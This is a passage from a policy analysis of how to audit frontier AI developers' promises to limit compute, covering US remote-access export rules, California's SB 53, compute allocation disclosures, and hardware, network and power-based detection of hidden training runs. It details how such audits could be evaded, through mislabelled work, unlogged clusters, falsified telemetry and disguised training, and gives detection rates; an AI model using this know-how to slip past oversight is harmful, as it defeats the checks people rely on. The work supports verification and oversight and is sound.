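The rule also covers intermediaries. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as including customers from other countries that train advanced models for a covered company or provide models to it. If a Malaysian firm rented the chips and trained a model for a Chinese client, the compute would count even though the client never logged in. In effect, BIS has added a test of who benefits to its test of ownership and control. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), compliance lawyers now have to find out both who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits.

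BIS also says that an older rule required a licence when a covered company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its compute. Suppose a Chinese company rents 4,000 H100s in a data centre of 10,000. Its 40% share falls below the older limit, but it is renting more than five times the new threshold. A percentage test alone would let a customer rent more chips without a licence by choosing a larger data centre.

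Separate sites count together if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Three such sites, each providing 300 H100s to Chinese companies, would therefore together exceed the limit.

BIS relies on customer checks to enforce these rules. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty continues after delivery, because a data centre that later starts serving covered companies above the threshold needs authorisation. Data centres that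 already served such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

### What the rule can teach about company promises

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates from its own model that chips rented remotely supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. In clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and in April, before it changed its model, it had put the overall share at more than a third. Even so, an inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss a large part of the compute that Chinese companies can use.

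The rule shows that a definition can be written to follow compute through subsidiaries, landlords and intermediaries. It is too early to say whether the definition works. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, but the largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop.

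The rule has several gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank videos, so BIS will have to verify that customers use the chips for nothing else. Chinese firms have previously obtained chips and computing capacity through intermediaries. The government confirmed a criminal investigation of one intermediary, Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because a bill to give it more power over remote access has not become law.

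The rule's main source of pressure is that BIS can threaten to stop future chip deliveries to a data centre that refuses to answer. An auditor hired by a developer to check a voluntary promise could not make that threat, but the developer is an important customer of its suppliers and could make answering the auditor a condition of its contracts. The rule also mostly concerns who has access to the chips, while a promise to limit capabilities research depends on how the chips are used.

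The presumption against data centres that don't answer would be worth copying. If a partner refused to answer, the auditor could count all the compute the partner might have supplied, or at least report that the total was incomplete. Without such a rule, a developer would benefit from choosing partners that kept poor records.

### Affiliates under California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) defines an affiliate as a person or company "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. This covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. It would not normally cover Amazon, whose 9% stake in Anthropic gives it little or no voting power.

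The Act uses this definition to decide which frontier developers count as large and so have additional duties. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A wealthy group therefore can't avoid those duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

The duties do not extend to affiliates' compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main requirements as published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of these requires an account of the chips a corporate group can use. An affiliate that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would itself be a frontier developer. But suppose one company pretrained a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and its sister company added 5 × 10^25 in later training. The model would have passed the threshold, though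 neither company would have used that much compute alone. The Act is unclear about whether to add the two amounts.

This is not really a drafting failure, because SB 53 does not limit anyone's training. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the Act as taking a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. A company that borrowed the Act's definition of an affiliate for a scaling promise would have to add the compute rules itself.

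It would also have to define control more precisely than the Act, which gives no percentage or other test. Under Anthropic's new structure, a company formed by its seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Lawyers could argue that either one controls Anthropic, so an affiliate clause should cover any AI company that either one controls.

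### Clauses and reports that would close the gaps

A promise that binds a corporate group might read: "We, every company we control, and every company that controls us or shares a controller with us will together use no more than 50,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research before June 1, 2027. Compute counts if any of us can decide what it is used for, whoever owns it. It also counts if someone else does the work at our request and gives us a model, training data or unpublished results."

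The word "together" is essential because a limit applied to each company separately would let a parent with three subsidiaries use 200,000. The parent also needs to sign the promise, since it can make its subsidiaries comply. A subsidiary can't bind its parent, so a promise about Google DeepMind's research would have to come from Alphabet to cover the rest of Google. If the group sold or spun off a research unit during the promised period, the unit's compute should still count for as long as the group kept a right to its results.

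For partners outside the group, the developer could disclose related-party compute, which its investors, joint ventures and contractors provide to it or use on its behalf. Companies already report many related-party dealings in dollars, but a checker would also need details of the chips, dates and purpose. Published contracts are unlikely to include these. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the capacity units that determine when Amazon's money becomes available, along with the price of each group of Broadcom chips. US rules allow such redactions if the information is confidential and not material to investors, but an auditor would need to see the unredacted contracts.

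Each significant partner could then sign a statement that the auditor can compare with the developer's account. For example, a cloud provider could confirm the chips it had delivered and state that it had run no other training for the developer and had given it no unpublished models or research. Dean and Larsen recommend that the developer's own report explicitly rule out the use of external compute for capabilities work. Such specific statements make it harder to mislead by omission and give executives a reason to check the facts before they sign. Because some partners own part of the developer, the auditor should also be able to inspect a sample of their records.

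A developer's use of outside models needs a separate report. Each month, the developer could list the models its staff and contractors used for capabilities research, how much they spent on each, and whether they trained on the answers. The auditor could ask the companies that sell the models to confirm the spending. It would also have to ask the cloud providers, because they bill their own customers and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. Models with downloadable weights may have no seller, but a developer that runs one on its own chips should already be counting that compute. These records would not reveal an employee who used a personal account, but such use would be hard to conceal across a whole research team.

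### Ordinary customers and investors

A boundary this broad might seem to cover people who have nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic's backers include venture firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026). All of them gain if Claude improves, as does every business that uses it. If benefit alone determined whose computing power counts, a promise by Anthropic could extend to data centres owned by its shareholders' other companies. Those companies never agreed to the promise, and Anthropic cannot make them comply.

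The objection is a good one against the widest form of the benefit test. The sample clause avoids most of the problem by counting outside work only if the developer requested it and received a model, data or unpublished results in return. It would not cover a fund that only owns shares or a bank that uses Claude to answer its customers. Two AI companies with the same minority investor would not become affiliates, because no one would control both. An investor that also supplied chips would have to report the chips but not the rest of its business.

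The drawback of drawing the line there is that a partner's compute would not count if the partner did useful research without being asked and offered the results later. The developer could still be required to report that it had received the results, so that others could judge how much they mattered. Published research should stay outside the boundary altogether, because everyone can use it and no auditor could trace its influence.

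A developer could exempt small partners by collecting statements only from those that provided more than, say, 760 H100-equivalents in total during the reporting period. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects its own rule, which has a similar threshold, to produce only around a hundred more licence applications a year, though many more data centres will have to check their customers. But a single developer has far fewer suppliers than the world's chip exporters have customers, so the work should be manageable.

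Even so, some partners will answer late or keep poor records. The auditor should not treat a missing statement from a small contractor as proof that the developer broke its promise. It could publish the most computing power that the contractor might have added. If the developer used 46,000 of its permitted 50,000 H100-equivalents and the contractor had at most 1,000, the developer would still be within its limit. If the missing statement came from a cloud provider that could have supplied 20,000, the auditor could not confirm that the developer had kept its promise.

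## Auditing how a developer divides its computing power

A developer with a million H100-equivalents might have the same contracts, chip register and electricity bills whether it used 50,000 of them for capabilities research or 650,000. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor check the reports. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argued for them on November 10, and Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week later. They wrote it quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

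### From job logs to a published report

The developer first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each database entry records the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time and who started the job. For research, the entry also identifies the code and data. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output was later used in training. It also includes the transcript, unless the developer has agreed with the customer not to keep one. Because AI agents now start many jobs themselves, the entries also link to one another, so an auditor could trace a training experiment back to the safety-testing agent that launched it.

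Much of this should already exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies have built systems to track their compute by project. But a log kept for budgeting may only show which team used the chips, and an auditor also needs to know what the team used them for.

The developer then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. In 8-bit arithmetic, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, but the ratio varies with the work. Suppose a developer uses 80,000 Blackwells for capabilities research and 800,000 H100s for everything else. At a ratio of 2.5, the Blackwells count as 200,000 H100s out of a total of one million, or 20%. If the true ratio were 3.5, the share would be 26%. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their ratios so that others can redo the calculation.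 A promise should also set the ratios in advance, because a developer close to its limit would gain by revising them.

Identical chips can perform differently. Nvidia routinely finds that its partners' clusters train models 8% to 12% more slowly than its own reference design with the same hardware, usually because of how the partners have configured them. If a developer gave its capabilities researchers the best-tuned clusters and everything else ran 10% slower, a reported 20% share of computing power for capabilities research would be 21.7% of the useful work.

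Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training itself, and any internal inference that supports these. The other categories are serving customers, running classifiers that detect misuse, and doing research with minimal effect on capabilities.

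The developer also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, chips down for repair and new racks that have not started work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration this is 7%, or 70,000 of a million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, so an auditor should not accept without checking that they were off. Idle chips also loosen a limit set as a share of total compute. A developer with a million chips that installed 100,000 more and left them idle could raise its capabilities research from 200,000 chips to 220,000 and still report 20%.

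Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Frequent reports limit how much work a developer can concentrate in a short period. If a 20% limit were averaged over a year, the developer could devote all of its million H100-equivalents to capabilities research for 73 days, long enough for five runs of 10^27 FLOP. Averaged over two weeks, the same limit would allow less than three days of capabilities research at full capacity in each reporting period.

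Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the developer had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the developer had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in this category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled a hundredth, the chance would fall to about one in four. Readers would notice a mislabelled project only if its description were honest, so the auditor should compare each description with the project's code.

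According to Lifland, the auditor has to check that the compute it can see is divided as the developer claims, and that the developer is not using other compute the auditor can't see. The second check depends on the same supplier confirmations and partner statements used to determine whose computing power counts.

### Cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with two imaginary reports, one from a developer going at full speed and one from a developer that has slowed down. The table applies the reports' percentages to a million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

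| Use | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 640,000 (64%) | 190,000 (19%) |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Other customer use | 190,000 (19%) | 510,000 (51%) |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 40,000 (4%) | 110,000 (11%) |
| Non-capabilities research | 40,000 (4%) | 110,000 (11%) |
| Idle | 70,000 (7%) | 70,000 (7%) |

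The capabilities share, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. This frees 460,000 H100-equivalents, of which 320,000 go to customers, so the developer can earn money from most of the computing power it gives up if customers want it. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar shift, but only once automated AI research passes a set risk threshold. A developer that promised this would need working logs long before it reached the threshold.

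If the developer doubled its compute every year, the 20% share would pass the original 660,000 H100-equivalents after about 21 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, which would not rise as the company bought more chips. If the cap included safety research, the auditor would not have to separate it from capabilities research. But every chip used for safety would leave one fewer for capabilities, and a company under pressure might cut the safety work first.

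Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a surge of progress in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors. They describe the estimate as rough, and it is for a tighter cap than the 20% in their illustration. The estimate presumably assumes that every leading developer keeps to the cap, since one company's restraint would not slow the others.

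It also depends on when the surge would otherwise come. The AI Futures Project estimated in August what various limits would achieve, using a simulation called the AI Futures Model with its members' median forecasts as the baseline. The one-year figure probably has a similar basis. But the members' medians for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. Recent evidence favours the earlier dates. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

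Perhaps the most important assumption is that progress depends heavily on research compute. A cut from 66% to 15% would leave researchers with less than a quarter of their chips. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. The assumption also rules out a surge driven by software alone, which is what Dean and Larsen most want to delay. If AI researchers could find better algorithms with few experiments, the cap would delay progress less.

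ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives another reason to expect a smaller effect. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might think. If a step took ten times more compute, a cut from 66% to 15% would set the developer back a little under two-thirds of a step.

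Dean and Larsen do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project also pointed out in August that keeping the percentage constant gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when the risks are higher and the models can help with safety research.

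### Research with more than one purpose

Suppose an alignment team finds a way to make a model follow long instructions more faithfully. This makes the model easier to control and lets customers give it harder work. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, all the compute used for this research counts as capabilities work. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, notes that the company itself decides what qualifies. If the project used 30,000 of a developer's million H100-equivalents, two developers of that size could honestly report capabilities shares three percentage points apart for the same work.

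Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot precisely define the line between capabilities and non-capabilities work. They think the exact line matters little as long as a developer cannot use compute on the non-capabilities side to make its models much more capable. That test is sensible for preventing evasion, but a developer at its limit would have to take chips from ordinary capabilities research to run an alignment project that also made its models much more capable, and might decide not to run it.

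In August, the AI Futures Project suggested requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge what the research was for. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. But researchers would be reluctant to use the company's best models and code if they had to publish them, which might make the safety research less useful. The project therefore proposed starting at about 5% of compute, allowing some exceptions, and raising the minimum to perhaps 25% if the results were good. Another drawback is that any capabilities findings would also reach developers that had made no promises.

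Alternatively, the auditor could estimate how much safety research helps capabilities and count that part as capabilities research. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumed that using 25% of compute for safety research would improve capabilities as much as using another 5% directly for capabilities research. At that one-to-five ratio, the 110,000 H100-equivalents of non-capabilities research in the slowed-down example would count as 22,000, raising the capabilities share from 20% to 22.2%. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it probably varies widely between projects.

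A developer may serve a customer's request in January and decide in June to train on the conversation, after it has published its January report. In the slowed-down example, if the developer later trained on a tenth of the customer use it had not counted, another 51,000 H100-equivalents would count as capabilities compute, and the share would rise from 20% to 25%. The developer would have to correct its earlier reports or decide at the time of each request whether it might train on the answer. In August, the AI Futures Project preferred that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor could check such a ban more easily, but companies would lose a valuable source of training data.

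Some experiments serve several teams. When a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, its researchers may also learn from the results which training method worked best. If the tests used 50,000 H100-equivalents, the auditor could count all, half or none of them as capabilities work, and the capabilities share would vary by up to five percentage points. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, all of them would count. A developer could reasonably choose another rule, but it would have to do so before knowing which rule favored it.

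Requiring a minimum share of compute for customers would make much of this unnecessary. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that developers devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers. If an auditor confirmed that figure and the developer did not train on the results, capabilities research could not exceed 30%, however the developer labeled the rest. Identifying customers' work is also easier than judging a researcher's purpose, because real customers have accounts and pay bills. In the slowed-down example, where customers use 51%, the same check would ensure only that capabilities research stayed below half.

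### How far a report could be wrong

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown. Developers have little reason to falsify these figures today, but a cap would make every extra chip for research valuable, and some people would look for ways to get more. A diagram in the proposal marks seven ways to defeat the procedure, five of which act before a job is safely in the database. Misclassification happens later and doesn't require an explicit lie, because a manager short of chips can usually find a safety benefit in a project. A team could also mislabel its work without telling the company's leaders.

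Dean and Larsen argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the developer had strong reasons to cheat. In August the AI Futures Project suggested several ways to strengthen an audit. Embedded evaluators could carry it out and interview staff with legal protection for reporting wrongdoing. AI systems could read confidential records for the auditors and then have their memories wiped. Auditors could also compare the logs with measurements from the data centre, such as traffic between chips.

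The proposal's summary of this argument does not state what the 6% is a share of, and the answer makes a large difference. The table shows what the 6% could mean for a developer that has a million H100-equivalents and reports exactly 20%.

| What the 6% refers to | True capabilities compute | True share | Excess over the 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capabilities compute | 212,000 | 21.2% | 6% |
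| Undeclared compute, on top of the reported million | 260,000 of 1,060,000 | 24.5% | 23% |
| All reported compute, with the error entirely in mislabelled work | 260,000 | 26% | 30% |

The last reading is the most natural, because the disclosures give every category as a share of all compute, and it is also the safest to assume. On that reading, a developer that reported 20% could be using almost a third more than its limit. To show that it was below 20%, it would have to report no more than 14%.

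A 6-point error matters more as the limit gets tighter. Under the 15% cap in Dean and Larsen's estimate, true use could reach 21%, which is 40% over the limit. In August the AI Futures Project modelled an allocation that left only 5% for capabilities research, and the same error could more than double that share. Publishing more reports would help with honest mistakes, which tend to cancel out over time, but cheating would skew the figures in the same direction every time.

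Even so, an audit this accurate would be useful. If the share of compute a developer spent on research went from 66% to a reported 20%, the true share would have fallen by at least 40 points, assuming the 66% figure was right. Rivals could be confident that the developer had moved most of its research compute to other work, though they could not be sure it had kept to the limit.

### Would a promise to delay one run need all this?

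Lifland argues that nearly every form of restraint, short of switching the chips off, needs this kind of accounting, because a developer can get around almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody is watching. For example, if the log records which model ran each inference job, an auditor can check Anthropic's waiting period by searching for the new model during the first 14 days and seeing what staff used it for. But the search proves little if another cluster is missing from the log. A promise to monitor all AI agents inside the company has the same weakness, since someone could turn off the monitoring on the missing cluster.

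A few promises require less auditing, such as a pledge to add no chips or to hold back a finished model. But ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

A promise to delay one large training run is a harder test of Lifland's argument, because an auditor could check it much more easily than a 20% cap. At 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents can perform about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP in six weeks. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take over a third of that, so an auditor who had reliably accounted for 70% of the compute could rule it out.

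However, important runs can be much smaller. If 6% of the compute were available for a hidden run, the developer could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Lifland therefore seems right that verifying even a training delay requires a nearly complete account of the developer's compute. The auditor has to recognise a large pretraining run, but can skip the most difficult part of the procedure, which is deciding whether every other experiment helps safety or capabilities.

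Lifland also argues that such a delay achieves little even if the developer keeps its promise, because researchers keep improving algorithms, code and training data during the delay. This "software overhang" could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once the training run starts, and someone could steal the unused improvements before then.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks without stopping other research would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period, if a developer maintained it throughout the surge, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because the first is a single delay and the second is a permanent rule. Anthropic also said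 it wanted the six weeks to protect its model weights and improve alignment, which an estimate of when capabilities arrive does not measure.

A cap on research compute also slows software progress, but it can create an overhang of its own. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of an international plan by the AI Futures Project, which would pause software progress while countries built up massive amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, that compute would speed up the surge the deal was meant to prevent. The same could happen inside one company. If the developer in the example doubled its total compute during a year with capabilities research capped at 20%, then dropped the cap, that research could jump from 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.32 million within days, twice as much as before the slowdown.

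The rebound may be weaker because, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains, progress brings in revenue, investment, talent and data, so a developer that has held back may have fewer of these resources for catching up. This is less reassuring when a developer moves its chips to serving customers, because it may well earn more during the slowdown than it would have otherwise.

The developer could promise to raise the cap gradually, but each step would have to be large enough for an auditor to detect. With an error of six percentage points, an auditor could not reliably tell 20% from 25%. Steps of ten points would be easier to check, but the first would let a developer with two million H100-equivalents add 200,000 to its capabilities research, as many as it used for that research when the cap began.

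## Checking training runs at the data centre

An auditor who relies on a developer's job log also has to test the log. Suppose a developer has promised to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP and has logged one run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That run may have been larger than recorded, or the developer may have left another run out of the log. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats these as separate problems. Checking the size of a declared run mostly takes documents and arithmetic. Showing that no run is missing is much harder, because the auditor has to account for what all the chips were doing.

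### The size of a declared run

A developer can calculate the size of a training run in FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. It can also calculate the size from the model, by counting six FLOP per parameter per training token. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures, because a developer that wanted to understate a run would then have to falsify two sets of records consistently. An auditor could make a third estimate from the electricity the run used.

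The comparison is coarse because honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. A developer that declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP could not use this comparison to prove that it had stayed below 10^26 FLOP. To leave a factor-of-two margin, it would have to declare no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cloud companies keep usage records independently of the developer. For billing and performance monitoring, they already track how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how fast the links between the chips were. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggest a large training run, and multiplying the chips' combined top speed by the hours used gives an upper limit on the run's computation. The EU would struggle to compel cloud companies to disclose this data, because about three-quarters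 of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead request it from their providers as proof of compliance, which suits a voluntary promise well. The data would be weaker evidence if a developer split a run among several providers or, like Google, owned the data centre.

They also suggest using a model's test performance to estimate how much compute went into it. Outsiders badly overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models, so this method is at best useful for choosing which runs to examine.

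### Snapshots and recomputation

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for governments that much of the later work on hidden runs builds on. Software built into each chip would pause the chip at random moments and save the part of the model's weights then in its memory. The software would also record a hash of those weights where the developer could not alter it. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew them could load a different model just beforehand.

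An inspector would later read the hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce weights that matched each hash. The developer would also have to supply a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and the saved intermediate versions of the model. The inspector would then recompute parts of the run to check whether the transcript led to those weights. Shavit thinks it is plausible that a developer could not invent a second transcript that produced the same millions of values, but does not prove it. A genuine transcript would show the run's total compute and how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

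Recomputing a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector checks only a sample. If the saved versions divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal segments, recomputing 30 of them takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 44 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, the inspector would very probably pick at least one of those, as with the sample of 30 projects from a compute report. Recomputed results seldom match the originals exactly because of small rounding differences, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance without letting a false transcript through. In *OVIG* (2026), a version of this idea, a customer publishes the acceptable margin before training starts, and a committee replays random intervals afterwards.

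*OVIG* is for customers who pay someone else to train a model and want to be sure they got the work they paid for. An auditor checking a scaling promise is instead worried that the developer did extra work. Recomputation helps indirectly, because a chip fully occupied with a confirmed job could not also have been training a secret model. But the auditor has to know how long the job should have taken. Suppose a developer logs six weeks of work on a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, when its software really reaches 50%. A fifth of the time would be free, enough for a hidden run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list estimating the best achievable utilisation among the unsolved research problems.

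### How many chips to inspect

If a fraction f of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run, and an inspector examines n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose a developer with a million H100-equivalents has promised to do no pretraining for six weeks but secretly carries out a run of 10^26 FLOP. If it spreads the run over the whole period at 40% utilisation, it needs about 3.5% of its chips. With 85 inspections, the chance of catching it is:

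1 − (1 − 0.035)^85 ≈ 0.95

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. If a developer used 3.5% of its chips for a run, the inspector would need to check no more than 85 chips, even if the developer had ten million. That would take about a month.

The calculation holds only if the inspector draws from a complete list of chips, since a chip missing from the list cannot be selected. The developer must also be unable to predict the selection or swap chips once it knows which ones the inspector has chosen. Every chip that took part must carry evidence that the inspector can read and recognise. If only half of them did, 85 inspections would catch the developer 78% of the time. But if chips saved their weights once every ten days on average, 98.5% of those used for the full six weeks would have saved at least one snapshot.

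A cap on FLOP is harder to check than a ban on new runs because a snapshot from early in a run does not show whether the developer later exceeded the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that the technology for his full scheme was not yet available. Many chips already in use also lack the security features the scheme needs.

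### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, designed for agreements between states. They think any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved security problems; some existing chips may need replacing |
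| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show how much the chips did, and a trusted cluster reruns a sample of the declared work | Someone has to build the sensors and the trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
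| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined operator could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. A private auditor can use whistleblowers and interviews, but not intelligence agencies.

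Secure hardware reports belong to the first layer. When a chip starts up, it can compute a hash of the software it loads and sign the hash with a secret key. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved software can then check the report remotely. Nvidia already offers a related feature, Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. But Scher and Thiergart warn in a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced government. A developer is a weaker opponent than a government, but it keeps the chips in its own building or a rented one, and Shavit notes that unlimited physical access can defeat these protections.

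Scher and Thiergart had more hope for a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described the wider family of such devices as at an early design stage.

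Nacicankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can also fit network taps to existing data centres. A tap can record traffic inside the building or between the building and the outside world, and an auditor can check the recording later. In an August TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) reported on a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo, a hardware firm in the field, describes its prototype in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The prototype combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A frontier run links tens of thousands of chips, so even a successful pilot would not show whether the method works at that scale.

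### Recognising training from electricity

Training and inference draw power differently. In a training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Ordinary inference only runs the model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, had used the chip's own readings instead. These need no extra equipment, but they are reported by the operator's software, so the operator could falsify them.

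Both teams taught a classifier to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. All three studies concern individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter could detect training across a whole site. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at that rate. A meter can detect this pattern if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

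| Study | What the researchers tested | Result without disguise | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, nine chip types | 98% accuracy | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added test for weight updates |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% detection | At least 99.9% |
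| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% detection in five minutes | 27% in five minutes; 87% within a day |

Disguising a training run also takes more time or compute. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In the site-level study, the disguise in the last column nearly doubled the compute that a small model needed to reach the same result. If that held for frontier models, an operator would need about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP to match an undisguised run of 10^26 FLOP, and the larger run would be easier to detect by counting chip-hours.

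False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a million monitored chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day. An auditor would therefore have to combine signals from many chips or watch a small sample. The site-level detector wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute recordings, or about three a day at an honest site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings before raising an alarm, the detector wrongly flagged roughly one honest site in a thousand over a day.

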